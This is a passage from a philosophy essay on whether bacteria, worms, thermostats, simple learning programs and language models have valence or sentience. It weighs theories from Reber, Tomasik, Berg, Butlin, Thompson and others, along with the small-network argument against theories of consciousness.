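The soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* faces decisions beyond where to swim. In hard times it can either become competent, taking up stray DNA from its surroundings, or turn into a tough, dormant spore, but it cannot do both. As Lyon explained in her earlier paper, the cells release two small signalling molecules with opposing effects, and the context determines which programme begins. The concentration of such molecules indicates things a cell cannot sense directly, such as how crowded its surroundings are. *B. subtilis* also has a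 general alarm, a protein called sigma-B, which switches on in random bursts when the cell runs short of energy. The bursts become more frequent as the shortage worsens.

This is a better case for valence than chemotaxis, because the outcome affects the cell's whole future and depends on more than one signal. Lyon calls the molecular signals inside bacteria "pushmi-pullyu representations", the philosopher Ruth Millikan's term for representations that indicate both how things are and what to do about it. The heat detector in Cochrane's imaginary creature does the same. Lyon and Kuchling's standard still excludes the thermostat, because no room temperature benefits or harms it.

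*The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* separates valence from the behaviour it helps to produce, which partly answers the suspicion that "discriminating advantage from harm" just means having useful reflexes. The paper counts a computation as basic only if it is necessary for survival, present in lineages that evolved independently, stable over evolutionary time, and impossible to build from other computations on its list. Valence meets all four conditions, but escape fails the last. To escape, an organism must evaluate something as harmful, locate it, turn its attention to a way out and mobilise the energy to leave, and any one of these can fail while the others work. On this theory, avoidance is a joint product of valence and several other computations. This improves on the movement version of the criterion, though amoebae still count as having valence.

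Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, express the evaluation as a formula. They suggest that researchers who want AI systems to share people's values start with how values arose in animals. They hypothesize that valence first connected an animal's internal needs with its movement through space. On their account, as early animals evolved more complex nervous systems, they began to use the same machinery to navigate an internal landscape of bodily conditions, such as temperature and energy reserves, and learning from delayed rewards came later.

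Their test case is the worm *C. elegans*, which can link cues from different senses but not, they say, cues that are separated in time. Its behaviour therefore reflects the present stimulus and not a prediction. Let γ be the concentration of attractants at the worm's location, weighted by what its body currently needs, and let θ be the angle between its heading and the direction in which γ rises fastest. The proposed signal is:

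valence signal = rate of change of log γ = (steepness of log γ) × (speed) × cos θ

Suppose log γ rises by 0.1 per millimetre, about a 10% rise in concentration, and the worm crawls at 0.2 millimetres a second. The signal is then +0.02 per second if the worm heads straight up the gradient, +0.01 at 60 degrees to it, zero at right angles, and −0.02 straight down. Doubling the concentration everywhere would not change these values, because the formula uses the logarithm. The second equality holds only while the worm's needs stay the same, since growing hunger would change γ even if the worm lay still.

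A worm that follows this signal with some random variation spends time in each place in proportion to γ, so it stays twice as long in a spot that is twice as rich. Sennesh and Ramstead propose the model but do not run it. They say the model would gain support if the neurons that monitor the body's internal state were found to signal relative changes, as some of the worm's sensory neurons appear to.

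The formula fits *E. coli* almost as well, since the bacterium also responds to relative changes over time. The formula resembles an earlier proposal by Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*. They define valence as the rate at which free energy falls, where free energy is roughly a measure of how badly an organism's expectations fit its sensations. Valence is therefore positive while the fit is improving and negative while it is getting worse.

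These proposals are plausible as theories of how animals navigate, but as theories of felt valence they have trouble with steady states. If valence were purely a rate of change, a toothache that stayed equally bad all night would have a valence of zero, even though it hurts. A worm lying still on a heap of food would also get a signal of zero. A defender can reply that the signal is only one ingredient of feeling, but then the worm and the bacterium have only that ingredient, which may not be enough for them to feel anything.

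### Feeling in every living cell

The psychologist Arthur Reber and his collaborators attribute valenced experiences to everything from bacteria to human beings, and describe these experiences as "feelings as states of preference" (Reber, Baluska and Miller, 2022, *All living organisms are sentient*). Their theory is called the Cellular Basis of Consciousness (CBC). Reber's original 2016 version applied to any creature that has flexible cell walls, senses its surroundings and can move. In *The CBC theory and its entailments*, Reber, Miller and colleagues (2023) defend a broader version, in which life and sentience always occur together.

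Reber and his colleagues argue that bacteria learn, form stable memories and communicate, and so solve problems. They also defend some controlled anthropomorphism, because people who see a fish flopping about in the bottom of a boat recognise its suffering at once without knowing what that suffering is like. They consider human beings a poor guide to where consciousness began, because human consciousness is the most sophisticated kind. If sentience began with the first cells, biologists no longer have to find the moment when a nervous system became complex enough to feel. *Biomolecular Basis of Cellular Consciousness via Subcellular Nanobrains* (Baluška, Miller and Reber, 2021) proposes a physical basis drawn from general cell biology, including the excitable membrane that separates a cell from its surroundings.

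The fish is a weak analogy for a bacterium. A fish has a brain and thrashes like other animals in distress, whereas *E. coli* can tumble even in excellent conditions. Placing sentience at the origin of life also does not explain why the first cell felt anything when the chemicals that formed it did not.

Woodruff (2016), in *Bacteria and the cellular basis of consciousness*, uses chemotaxis to argue against bacterial sentience. If bacteria are sentient and sentience has effects, it should play some part when a bacterium swims to food. But the known receptors, messenger proteins and roughly thirty genes that build the motor seem to explain the behaviour completely, so Woodruff applies Occam's razor and leaves sentience out of the explanation.

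A supporter of the CBC can reply that the theory reduces sentience to biological processes, so if it is correct, the molecular explanation already includes sentience under another name. Similarly, a chemist who explains how H₂O puts out a fire has not shown that water played no role. Woodruff's reasoning might also wrongly imply that burns are painless, because a complete molecular account of how a burn leads to a scream may not mention pain.

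Both replies are fair, but neither shows that bacteria have feelings. People have independent grounds for believing in human pain, starting with their own, and can then ask which brain process it is. Nobody has comparable grounds for believing that *E. coli* feels anything. Woodruff's argument therefore means that chemotaxis cannot count as evidence for the theory, but it does not show that bacteria feel nothing.

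His other argument is that if human sentience grew out of bacterial sentience, there should be some genetic continuity between them. His model of such continuity is the Hox genes, which control the development of body segments in animals as different as flies and people. The genes for bacterial chemotaxis show no such continuity with animals that have nervous systems. A defender might reply that evolution can preserve a function while replacing the parts, or that the same function can evolve repeatedly. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* even counts independent evolution as evidence that a function is basic. But repeated evolution is an awkward defence for Reber, who holds that animal feeling developed from the feeling of the first cells.

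Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024) reply to the 2023 paper at length in *Cell consciousness*. They object that Reber and his colleagues treat "sentience", "consciousness", "cognition" and "intelligence" as near-synonyms, so evidence that a cell processes information seems to count as evidence that it feels. They also object that the theory now claims more than it once did. It originally attributed only the most primitive consciousness to cells, but it now attributes self-awareness to them and, when they cooperate, knowledge of what other cells know. Researchers have found evidence for that last ability in only a few large-brained animals.

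The dissenters also find no convincing evidence that bacteria can learn to associate one thing with another. Some bacteria do respond to one change, such as in temperature, as if a change in oxygen were about to follow, but this response evolved, rather than being learned, because the two changes often occur together. In *Debunking a myth*, Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues (2021) had already accused the theory's supporters of wrongly assuming that a cell's actions must be either rigid or conscious, when cells can adjust their physiology in complex ways without being conscious.

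Reber and his colleagues also appeal to anaesthetics, which affect plants as well as animals. They ask why a species that feels no pain would respond to compounds that block pain. Robinson and colleagues answer that anaesthetics act on ion channels and other cell components that plants and animals share. They also reject the theory's suggestion that plants dose themselves for relief, because plants store these compounds in sealed compartments and release them only when a cell ruptures and dies. The compounds deter or sedate whatever is eating the plant.

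Some of the dissent is weaker than the rest. Robinson and colleagues write that a few reactions and a fairly simple system of equations describe bacterial navigation, "leaving no place for consciousness", and that a cell makes no choice because its current state determines what it does. But a person's current brain state may also determine what that person does, and a much larger set of equations might describe the brain. So neither determinism nor a complete physical description distinguishes the bacterium from the brain.

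Evidence from human brains counts more strongly against the idea that every cell is conscious. Damage to certain brain regions abolishes consciousness while most of the body's cells stay alive. Nervous systems also carry out reflexes, motor programming and subliminal perception without awareness, which is hard to explain if every nerve cell is conscious. Tomasik, facing a similar objection about programs, replies that such subsystems might be conscious "to themselves" without the person knowing. He cites the sedative midazolam, which blocks memory formation. Doctors in Germany reported that patients on it moaned and even screamed during endoscopies, though most remembered nothing afterwards. This shows that people can feel pain without reporting it later. But the patients' behaviour was evidence of pain at the time, and there is no similar evidence that a liver cell feels anything.

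Robinson and colleagues concede that most theories of consciousness are based largely on humans and could overlook very different minds. They suggest searching other organisms for functional and anatomical markers of the most basic human experiences. Reber could object that this still favours organisms that resemble humans. But without some comparison with humans, it is hard to see what would count as evidence of feeling.

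### Tiny moral weights and enormous numbers

In arguing that simple reinforcement-learning programs matter morally, Tomasik needs neither life nor cells. His argument has three premises:

1. Sentience comes in degrees, which depend on how many welfare-related operations a mind performs and how complex they are.
2. Today's reinforcement-learning programs perform simplified versions of some important operations in animal minds.
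3. Those operations are relevant to welfare.

He concludes that the programs deserve a very small but nonzero amount of moral consideration. He was writing in 2014 about programs far simpler than today's AI systems.

Tomasik compares "conscious" to "table", since both words refer to a loose cluster of features, none of which is decisive on its own. One of his examples is a robot with sensors for light, temperature and energy. It computes which reading departs most from its usual level of reward, broadcasts the result to its other parts, and records it in a log that it can report from. This is a rough version of what global workspace theory, a leading theory of consciousness, requires. Tomasik thinks the robot is marginally sentient, though most people would say it isn't sentient at all. He adds that if sentience had appeared suddenly during evolution, two wholly unconscious parents must once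 have had a fully conscious child, which is hard to believe when their brains were so alike.

That argument supports gradual change, but sentience might have developed gradually over many generations of animals and still be entirely absent from simpler systems such as this program. Baldness also comes in degrees, yet a man with a full head of hair is not slightly bald. To reach his conclusion, Tomasik has to show that the program has at least some sentience, and his main evidence is the resemblance between prediction errors and dopamine bursts.

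Anyone defending the third premise needs to say which part of the program is relevant to welfare. Tomasik separates liking from learning. Trained animals release dopamine when a cue signals a reward, but the main pleasure comes from consuming it. He therefore suggests that the reward, *r*, is the counterpart of pleasure, rather than the prediction error. But in that case a programmer could eliminate the two-button program's suffering by adding a constant to both rewards, without changing which button it favours.

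Tomasik does not consider these programs a top priority, though he expects them to matter more as industry, robotics and video games use more of them. The difficulty is that even tiny weights add up when the numbers are huge. If one run of a simple program counts for a billionth of a person, a trillion runs count for a thousand people. The totals are larger still for anyone who also gives weight to bacteria. By a common estimate, Earth has around 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells. At a weight of 10⁻²⁰ each, they would together count for ten billion people, more than the human population.

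One could take this result to refute the weights, or accept that bacteria warrant concern, but the result depends heavily on how the weights arise. Suppose that sentience depends on ten capacities and that a simple agent has each to a degree of 1%. If the degrees average out, the agent has 1% of full sentience. If they multiply, because each capacity matters only in the presence of the others, it has 10⁻²⁰ of full sentience. Tomasik seems to lean towards this kind of interaction, since he guesses that people would care less about a process of liking if it occurred in isolation. But his premises do not settle whether the degrees average or multiply, and in this example the choice changes the answer by a factor of 10¹⁸.

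He also argues that people who think consciousness is all or nothing should give these programs some probability of being conscious. The expected total of sentience can be the same as if each program had a small degree of it, but the risk is different. If each of a trillion agents has a billionth of a person's sentience, together they certainly have as much as a thousand people. If there is instead a one-in-a-billion chance that all such agents are fully sentient, probably none of them matters, but there is a remote chance of a moral catastrophe. Some people will reasonably give the second case less weight in their decisions.

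Counting agents is also a problem because, as Tomasik himself observes, it is not clear where an agent ends and its environment begins. Another problem is that we would need to know whether a program's states are good or bad for it before we could use a large total to decide whether to run more programs or fewer.

### Prediction error as feeling

In *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, Cameron Berg (2026) argues that valence is prediction error measured relative to a goal, and that this explains why it is positive or negative. On his account, a learner needs a goal, actions, an evaluation of their results and a way of changing its behaviour in response. The evaluation must have a direction, because otherwise it could not determine which way the behaviour should change. Berg argues that this evaluation is a computation when seen from outside and a feeling when seen from inside.

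Berg compares asking why the computation should be felt at all to asking why molecular motion should be hot. Signed evaluation and felt valence are both positive or negative, come in degrees and relate to goals, so he thinks the best explanation is that they are the same thing. He also cites evidence that they vary together. In one experiment, researchers gave people the painkiller remifentanil while keeping the dose and the painful heat constant. The drug's benefit doubled when participants expected relief and disappeared when they expected harm.

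Such experiments show that evaluation shapes feeling in people, who are already conscious, but not that it produces feeling wherever it occurs. Berg puts the burden of proof on the dualist, who thinks that feeling is something more than the physical process. But an opponent can agree that feeling is a physical process and deny that evaluation is that process. Cochrane, for example, identifies pain with a higher-level monitor that a simple learner lacks.

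Berg's mathematical argument confuses a sign that marks good or bad with one that marks direction. Most modern AI systems learn through gradients, which indicate how the error would change if each internal number, or parameter, increased slightly. For a system with one parameter, *w*, and an error of (*w* − 3)², the gradient is +4 at *w* = 5, so the system should lower *w*, and −4 at *w* = 1, so it should raise *w*. The error is 4 in both cases, so the two states are equally bad, though their gradients have opposite signs. The sign shows whether to raise or lower *w*, just as the difference in speed between a Braitenberg cart's wheels distinguishes left from right.

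Bad outcomes that a learner fully expects are also a problem for Berg's account. He grants that an agent that expects a large penalty and receives it is in a negative state, because the outcome thwarts a goal. In the simplest case, where the task ends at once, the prediction error is −1 − (−1) = 0, and the agent learns nothing. Yet Berg also writes that the feeling is the signal that drives learning, and that without learning there is no feeling. So either the expected penalty does not feel bad, or something other than the learning signal makes it feel bad. Tomasik's suggestion that liking corresponds to the reward avoids this problem, but it brings back the arbitrary constant.

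Berg excludes thermostats because they follow a rule fixed by their designers instead of learning one. By the same reasoning, he should probably exclude *E. coli* swimming towards food, since natural selection fixed its rule. On his view, the two-button program has a minimal form of consciousness because it adjusts its own values. Reber takes almost the opposite position, including the bacterium and excluding the program.

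Berg accepts what follows for AI. Training a large model involves billions of updates, and he suspects that the experience is mostly negative because each update starts from an error. That inference depends on a convention, since engineers usually train language models to minimise a loss that is the negative of a score, and maximising the score would produce the same updates. In his view, a system with a fixed rule is like the thermostat, but language models also adapt to new information within a conversation, so they might have experiences in use as well as in training.

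He reports that ChatGPT alone was handling over 2.5 billion prompts a day in early 2026, each of which involved thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the model. Nobody has a method for choosing how much weight to give each pass. If each counted for a billionth of a second of human experience, a day's use would add up to between about 40 minutes and 7 hours. If each counted for a millionth of a second, the total would be 29 to 290 days.

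### What the word still explains

If bacteria, worms and two-button programs all have valence, calling something valenced reveals little about its inner workings. The word can still be useful, as "memory" is for both people and magnetic tape. In *E. coli* it groups together serine, certain sugars and other substances that have the same effect on the motors. It also helps describe the cell's response to a mixture of an attractant and a repellent, which, as Lyon notes, is not simply the sum of its responses to each. A chemist could describe all this in terms of CheY-P, but that description wouldn't help compare the bacterium with a worm, whose neurons do a similar job by other means.

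*The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* recommends checking whether evaluation can fail separately from sensing and movement, and the word "valence" is most informative when it can. Bacteria without CheR and CheB still detect attractants and turn their motors, but they can no longer compare the present with the recent past in the normal way. A thermostat may pass the same test, because its comparison with the set point can fail while its thermometer and boiler still work. So the test identifies a distinct evaluative part, but it does not show that such parts are any less common.

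A problem arises when valence in the functional sense is taken to imply feeling. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind*, a paper from 2026, defines sentience as a capacity for valenced responses, explains these as meaningful experiences of preference, and offers bacteria that avoid toxins as a basic example. This definition treats the bacteria's response as an experience without adding any evidence about bacteria. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, a review from the same year, uses "affect" for valenced states that influence motivation, learning and action, without assuming that these states are felt. It also considers the physiologist Michel Cabanac's proposal that pleasure lets animals weigh competing needs, and notes that this could explain their choices without showing that every such choice involves conscious pleasure. A biologist can say that *E. coli* have valence in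 the functional sense without knowing whether killing them harms anyone.

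## The view that consciousness or life, not behaviour, draws the line

Someone who accepts that *E. coli* has functional valence can still deny that it enjoys serine. Two replies to the liberality objection likewise keep the behavioural criterion broad but add a separate requirement. One requires consciousness, so that only a conscious being's valence amounts to pleasure or pain. The other requires life, on the grounds that only a being that has to keep itself going has anything to gain or lose.

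### Valence that nobody feels

In a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin asks what it takes, apart from consciousness, to have experiences that feel good or bad. This separates a theory of valence, which explains what makes a state positive or negative, from a theory of consciousness, which explains why anyone feels it. *E. coli* might meet the conditions for valence through its CheY-P signal without meeting those for consciousness.

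The division is only useful if valence can occur without consciousness. Pober, in *Non-Experiential Evaluation*, argues that it does so even in people. In an experiment by Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger, participants saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them, and afterwards reported no change in how they felt. Compared with a control group, thirsty participants then poured themselves more of a fruit drink after happy faces and less after angry ones. In a second experiment, participants took only a sip, and happy faces raised both their ratings of the taste and the price they put on the drink, while angry faces lowered both. Faces shown this briefly also activate the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, and alter the skin's electrical conductance, which suggests that they do more than change people's beliefs about the drink.

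Pober's conclusion that unconscious affect has exactly the same functional role as felt affect is too strong, because felt pleasure also enables people to report that they feel good, which these participants did not do. The faces might also have caused feelings too faint to show up on a rating scale. Still, the experiments make it plausible that valence can influence choices without being felt.

People who make adjustments unconsciously are otherwise conscious, whereas a bacterium may have no conscious states at all. In *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, the philosopher Evan Thompson (2022) warns against inferring that chemotaxis is unconscious from the fact that people can make similar adjustments unconsciously. Many of those adjustments, such as small corrections of posture, depend on the person being awake and acting.

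Pober has an evolutionary argument that does not rely on this comparison. Once early animals could move, they needed a way to compare food, danger and temperature. Unfelt evaluation would have been enough, and if feeling takes extra resources, natural selection would have favoured unfelt evaluation first. But this assumes that feeling is an addition to the evaluation. If feeling is the evaluation itself, seen from inside, as Cameron Berg holds, it takes no extra resources.

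The division makes the liberality objection harmless for moral status if only sentient beings have interests that count. One could then attribute functional valence to bacteria without owing them anything. Butlin describes sentience as arguably sufficient for moral status but says only that it may be necessary. Kammerer argues in *Ethics without sentience* that if the mind is wholly material, consciousness probably has no special moral significance. If he is right, showing that bacteria are unconscious does not settle whether they matter morally. Anyone who gives moral weight to preferences or goals, whether or not they are felt, would need another reason to exclude bacteria.

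Even if sentience is necessary for moral status, the original difficulty remains for the theory of consciousness, which now has to exclude the bacterium, the thermostat, the cart and the learning program without excluding animals that feel.

### Conscious networks of two to nine neurons

Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, doubt that current theories of consciousness can draw this line. For each of several influential models, they describe a tiny neural network that has the feature the model ties to consciousness but that hardly anyone would call conscious.

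| Proposed basis of consciousness | Small network that has it | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing, in which signals loop back | Two neurons connected to each other | 2 |
| A closed loop of perception and action | A temperature sensor that switches a heater | 2 |
| Synchronised firing | Three interconnected neurons | 3 |
| Resonance between competing neurons and their inputs | Three competitors, three inputs and one neuron that controls vigilance | 7 |
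| Complexity | Three loosely connected clusters of three | 9 |

The perception–action loop is a thermostat, so at least one theory of consciousness, taken literally, admits the very system it was supposed to exclude.

The nine-neuron network is a response to the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman, who measured complexity by looking for a cluster of neurons with many internal states and only loose connections to the rest of the network. In the small version, *p* bits describe the state of each neuron, which gives it 2ᵖ possible states. The three neurons in a cluster agree on the first bit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, on the second in 50, on the third in 25, and so on. The time they need is:

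100 + 50 + 25 + … + 200/2ᵖ = 200 × (1 − 1/2ᵖ) milliseconds

This total never reaches 200 milliseconds, however large *p* is. With *p* = 10, a cluster settles into one of 1,024 states in 199.8 milliseconds, and with *p* = 20 there are more than a million possible states. No real neuron could operate that fast, so the example is a stronger objection to the mathematical measure than to a theory about actual brains.

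Herzog and colleagues also reject some obvious fixes. Requiring a minimum number of neurons doesn't help, because ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its neighbours, seem no more likely to be conscious than three. Requiring attention adds only one more input, from a second group of neurons that could also be very small. Requiring cognition doesn't help either, since a pocket calculator finds the square root of 2 faster than most people. They accept that recurrence, attention and complexity all contribute to consciousness, but deny that any of them is enough.

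The same strategy works against some theories of valence. Cochrane's theory requires a monitor for pain, which an engineer could build from two detectors and a multiplier. The theory therefore excludes the plain heat-avoiding loop, but not the same loop with those three parts added.

In *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) made the argument one of four tests and applied them to 13 theories. One is global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many otherwise separate processes. They find that two outlying neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace would meet the theory's requirements. They add that the immune system also seems to have a broadcasting structure, though the theory's supporters do not think it conscious. Large systems are a problem too, because the theory must explain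 why a person seems to have only one consciousness when a human brain contains billions of small networks with the right structure.

Integrated information theory gives the oddest results for the systems in this dispute. It measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ, which depends on how the parts of a system affect one another. Φ is always zero in a feedforward network, where signals travel only one way, and always above zero in a recurrent one. The Braitenberg carts would have no consciousness, because their wires run only from sensor to motor, and neither would a thermostat modelled as a sensor that drives a switch. But the theory's supporters accept that two neurons connected in a loop are conscious, and *E. coli* also contains a loop, since its receptors' activity affects their methylation, which in turn affects their activity. The line would therefore fall between the cart and the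 bacterium, and adding a wire from motor back to sensor might put the cart on the same side as the bacterium.

A theory's supporters can avoid such results by requiring more than a simple mechanism. Doerig and colleagues argue that this can lead to the opposite problem, which they call the other-systems argument. Some theories, for example, tie consciousness to loops between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. That requirement excludes tiny networks, but it also excludes any animal without a thalamus, and these theories do not explain what the thalamus contributes that another structure could not. Theories of consciousness thus face the same choice between liberalism and chauvinism that Block described.

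### Replies to the small-network argument

One reply is to accept the result and attribute a tiny amount of consciousness to the small networks. Herzog and colleagues ask what would then happen if two conscious networks of three neurons each were connected. The two consciousnesses might merge, stay separate, or give way to many new ones, and the theories don't determine which. On this reply, consciousness also no longer excludes simple systems, because the two-neuron loop would meet both requirements for sentience as soon as one of its signals carried valence.

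Michel and Lau, in *Higher-order theories do just fine*, reply that some theories already demand more than a small network can supply. On higher-order theories, a state is conscious when its owner represents being in that state. Doerig and colleagues had argued that such a representation is either an ordinary human thought, which other systems may lack, or the second stage of any two-stage computation, which is trivial to build. Michel and Lau reject both readings. Their own version involves a mechanism that does three things:

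1. It distinguishes activity that the senses have triggered from activity that the brain has produced itself, as in imagination.
2. It distinguishes meaningful signals from noise.
3. It passes the result to a general system for forming beliefs and making rational decisions.

This certainly excludes *E. coli* and the thermostat. But a small network could probably do a crude version of the first two items, so the exclusion depends mostly on the third, a general system for forming beliefs. It is much harder to say whether a bee or a fish has one. Doerig and colleagues warn that an ingredient added to exclude small networks may explain more about consciousness than the theory's original mechanism, and that worry seems fair here.

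Global workspace theory can also be made more demanding. Naccache (2020), in *Hard but so valuable to define hard criteria for empirical theories*, maintains that the version he helped to develop can solve the small-network argument. It could draw on ignition, the sudden, self-sustaining burst of activity that occurs about a quarter of a second after a stimulus when a person becomes aware of it. Ignition alone would not be enough, because *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) describes a miniature workspace in which one neuron controls ignition and another handles the processing. Self-monitoring is more promising. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, require a conscious machine to detect its own errors and track what it does and does not know, as well as to broadcast information.

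Defenders can instead limit the theory's scope. Psychologists developed global workspace theory to explain why a person is aware of some information but not other information, so it might apply only to creatures that are already capable of consciousness. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) uses the philosopher Jonathan Birch's distinction between two readings. On the cautious reading, a broadcasting network is sufficient for consciousness in healthy human adults. On the ambitious reading, specialised modules that compete for access to a workspace are evidence of consciousness in any system. The cautious reading avoids the small-network argument, but it has no implications for bacteria, so it cannot exclude them. Using a theory of consciousness to draw the line between systems requires something closer to the ambitious reading.

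*A Case for AI Consciousness* argues that if small networks are unconscious and the theory correctly sorts the states of people, then people must have some further feature that the networks lack. The paper also observes that most functional theories face this problem because theorists reasonably prefer simple theories, which simple systems can satisfy. A theory too complicated for any small network to satisfy would be less attractive because of its complexity.

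Large systems also test the division of labour. Researchers at Anthropic found that the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a small set of internal representations that it is poised to put into words and also uses in reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache regard this set as an analogue of the global workspace. When the researchers replaced the representation of "Spanish" with "French" while the model was processing a Spanish passage, it named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But it kept writing in Spanish, which suggests that this routine did not depend on the workspace.

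Dehaene and Naccache think the model has many of the ingredients of consciousness, but point out that it has no body to send it signals of pleasure or pain. Consciousness and valence are separate conditions, so the model may come closer than a bacterium to satisfying a theory of consciousness even though there is a weaker case that it has valence.

### Having something at stake

Life might be what small networks lack. Michel and Lau make the related suggestion that a machine able to do in real time what a conscious brain does might have to be so brain-like that it would be essentially biological. Those who draw the line at life usually argue more directly that a thermostat's set point matters to whoever chose it but not to the thermostat, which has nothing to lose.

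Thompson develops this idea within enactivism, an approach that explains life and mind with the same concepts. It builds on the work of the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who characterised living things as autopoietic, or self-producing. In a cell, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane holds together the conditions that the reactions need. Later enactivists added two features:

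- Precariousness: the cell's processes run down if they are separated from the network that supports them.
- Adaptivity: the cell can distinguish conditions that bring it closer to breaking down from conditions that take it further away, and it acts accordingly.

The philosopher Hans Jonas, on whom this tradition draws, held that such a being has a "concern" for its own continuation. This concern lies in the way the organism exists, rather than in a thought or an emotion, since the organism stays the same individual only by constantly replacing the material it is made of.

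All the machines fail by this standard. The Braitenberg cart gets no fuel or repairs from the lamp it drives towards. The two-button program receives +1 or −1, but the computer runs equally well either way. A robot that finds its own charging point is a closer case, because it will stop running if it doesn't reach one. But it doesn't make its own parts, and a flat battery leaves it intact until someone recharges it. Simulated bodily needs, like those in an agent associated with the neuropsychologist Mark Solms, give the program a variable to keep in range, but the program's existence doesn't depend on that variable.

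*E. coli* passes this test because, if it runs out of energy for long enough, it can no longer maintain its membrane or replace its proteins, and it soon ceases to exist. Thompson uses chemotaxis as an example of self-production combined with adaptivity. The connection between steering and survival is looser than this example suggests, since Adler's mutants swim towards galactose that they cannot digest. But the cell's survival is still at stake, even when a particular sugar does not help it.

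So this reply rules out the thermostat, the vehicles and the program as counterexamples, but not the bacterium. It may satisfy people who thought the criterion absurd mainly because it included machines, but it will not satisfy those who find bacterial pleasure just as absurd.

The philosopher Fred Adams makes a similar complaint about cognition. He objects that biologists who start from the needs of living things count far too much behaviour as cognitive, and he reserves the term for behaviour that depends on states with conceptual content. Sims, in *A Continuum of Intentionality*, replies that even if every organism has some cognition, it doesn't follow that everything an organism does is cognitive. One could give the same reply about valence, which would keep the concept from becoming trivial but would not exclude bacteria.

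### Whether all life could be sentient

Thompson asks whether having something at stake is enough for feeling. He sets out how an enactivist might argue that it is, and the argument comes down to four steps:

1. A precarious system that regulates itself in relation to its own survival responds to events according to their value for it. Enactivists call this sense-making.
2. Every living thing is such a system.
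3. Sense-making requires feelings of attraction and repulsion.
4. Therefore every living thing is sentient.

Thompson finds the third step unsupported because the idea of responding to value does not imply feeling that value. He agrees with Woodruff that feeling does not seem necessary to explain what bacteria do. He likewise objects that Jonas, Varela in his later work, and Reber and colleagues move from responsiveness to feeling without explaining the connection. Immune systems and insect colonies pose a further difficulty, because both are candidates for the kind of self-sustaining organisation that step 1 describes, yet people do not think of them as sentient individuals.

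Another question is what happens to a cell's feelings when the cell belongs to a larger organism. Reber and Baluška propose that each cell keeps its own sentience and contributes to a larger whole. Thompson compares this with Leibniz's example of hearing the roar of the sea without being able to pick out any single wave. Integrated information theory and global workspace theory face a similar puzzle about the many small networks within one brain.

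Thompson mentions another argument that could support step 3, based on Jonas's claim that only a living being can recognise life. A physicist who knew only equations would see molecules but would not recognise the organism. People recognise an organism as something that acts for its own sake because they know from their own case what being alive is like, and that experience includes feeling. Thompson says that this may justify attributing feeling to all living things, but only for those who reject the idea that the question must be framed in the terms of natural science. Even then, the argument is not evidence about what happens in a bacterium.

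He is equally critical of the view that only animals are sentient, which he tentatively defended in 2007. One reason he gave then was that a creature can be aware of something only if it can form intentions about it. He now thinks he was confusing having a feeling with recognising it as one's own. Others appeal to the electrical excitability of nerve cells, but amoebae, plants and swimming bacteria have excitable cells too. Nervous systems seem to add large electrical fields, which many neurons produce by firing together and which change between sleep and waking. The two sides disagree about whether feeling requires such fields.

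Godfrey-Smith decides against bacterial sentience, writing that "feeling just seems to not be part of the picture". Thompson answers that he has no trouble seeing feeling there, and that his perception of life changed when the biologist Lynn Margulis showed him her films of microbes. Neither impression is much of an argument. Thompson thinks the dispute is circular, because finding out which creatures are sentient requires a tested theory of consciousness, and testing the theory requires assumptions about which creatures are sentient.

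He concludes that the case for sentience in all living things is inconclusive, and so is the case for restricting it to animals. He therefore supports neither the claim that bacteria definitely feel nor the claim that they definitely don't. He also sets aside whether *only* living things can be sentient. Excluding thermostats and programs depends on that claim, so it needs a separate defence.

### Butlin's argument from reproduction

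Butlin attacks that claim directly. He considers the suggestion that AI systems lack a "substantive good", meaning that nothing is really good or bad for them because only living, self-maintaining systems have the necessary interests. He answers in three steps:

1. Animals have valenced experiences about events outside themselves, such as those connected with reproduction.
2. Non-living systems can replicate the internal processes that underlie these experiences.
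3. Conscious experiences depend on what happens inside a system.

If all three are true, a non-living system could have valenced experiences without maintaining itself. The argument does not show that any existing program has such experiences, since a program would still need the right internal processes, for which Butlin gives separate conditions.

The first step is hard to deny. Courtship and mating use up energy and expose animals to predators, and Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn. If spawning feels good to a salmon, the pleasure does not track the fish's own survival. A defender of the life-based view could count reproduction as part of what is at stake. As Thompson notes, some theories of minimal life, such as the chemist Tibor Gánti's, already count reproduction as part of what makes a system alive. But this changes the original reason for the restriction, which was that a thermostat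 has nothing at stake because it does not have to keep itself in existence. Having offspring does not keep the parent in existence.

The second and third steps are easier to resist. The salmon's pleasure may be about spawning, but the salmon is alive, and its metabolism is a process inside it. A defender can therefore accept that experience depends on internal features and insist that self-production is one of them. On this view, a computer that copied the signals in the salmon's brain would have copied only some of what matters. Butlin's argument defeats the view that valence must be about staying alive, but not the view that only living things can have it.

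The second view then needs another reason. The original reason was that a living thing's states are good or bad for it because they affect its survival, but the salmon shows that this need not be so. If metabolism matters for some other reason, perhaps because consciousness depends on it, the view becomes part of a theory of consciousness rather than an alternative to drawing the line at consciousness. Its supporters would then have to explain why consciousness needs metabolism itself and not just the signals that metabolism sustains.

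## Requiring flexible behaviour or learning

Restricting valence to living things does not exclude *E. coli*, and restricting it to conscious things requires a theory of consciousness that nobody has. Many writers therefore add a further behavioural condition to approach and avoidance. Some require flexibility, so that a creature's response depends on its circumstances, while others require learning, so that its response depends on what has happened to it before. Both conditions seem to exclude mere reflexes, which people usually have in mind when they find the original criterion absurd.

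### Flexible behaviour and learned behaviour

A system behaves flexibly if it responds differently to the same stimulus depending on its internal state or the context. It learns if past outcomes change how it responds. A newly hatched animal that eats when hungry and ignores food when full is flexible, even if it has not yet learned anything.

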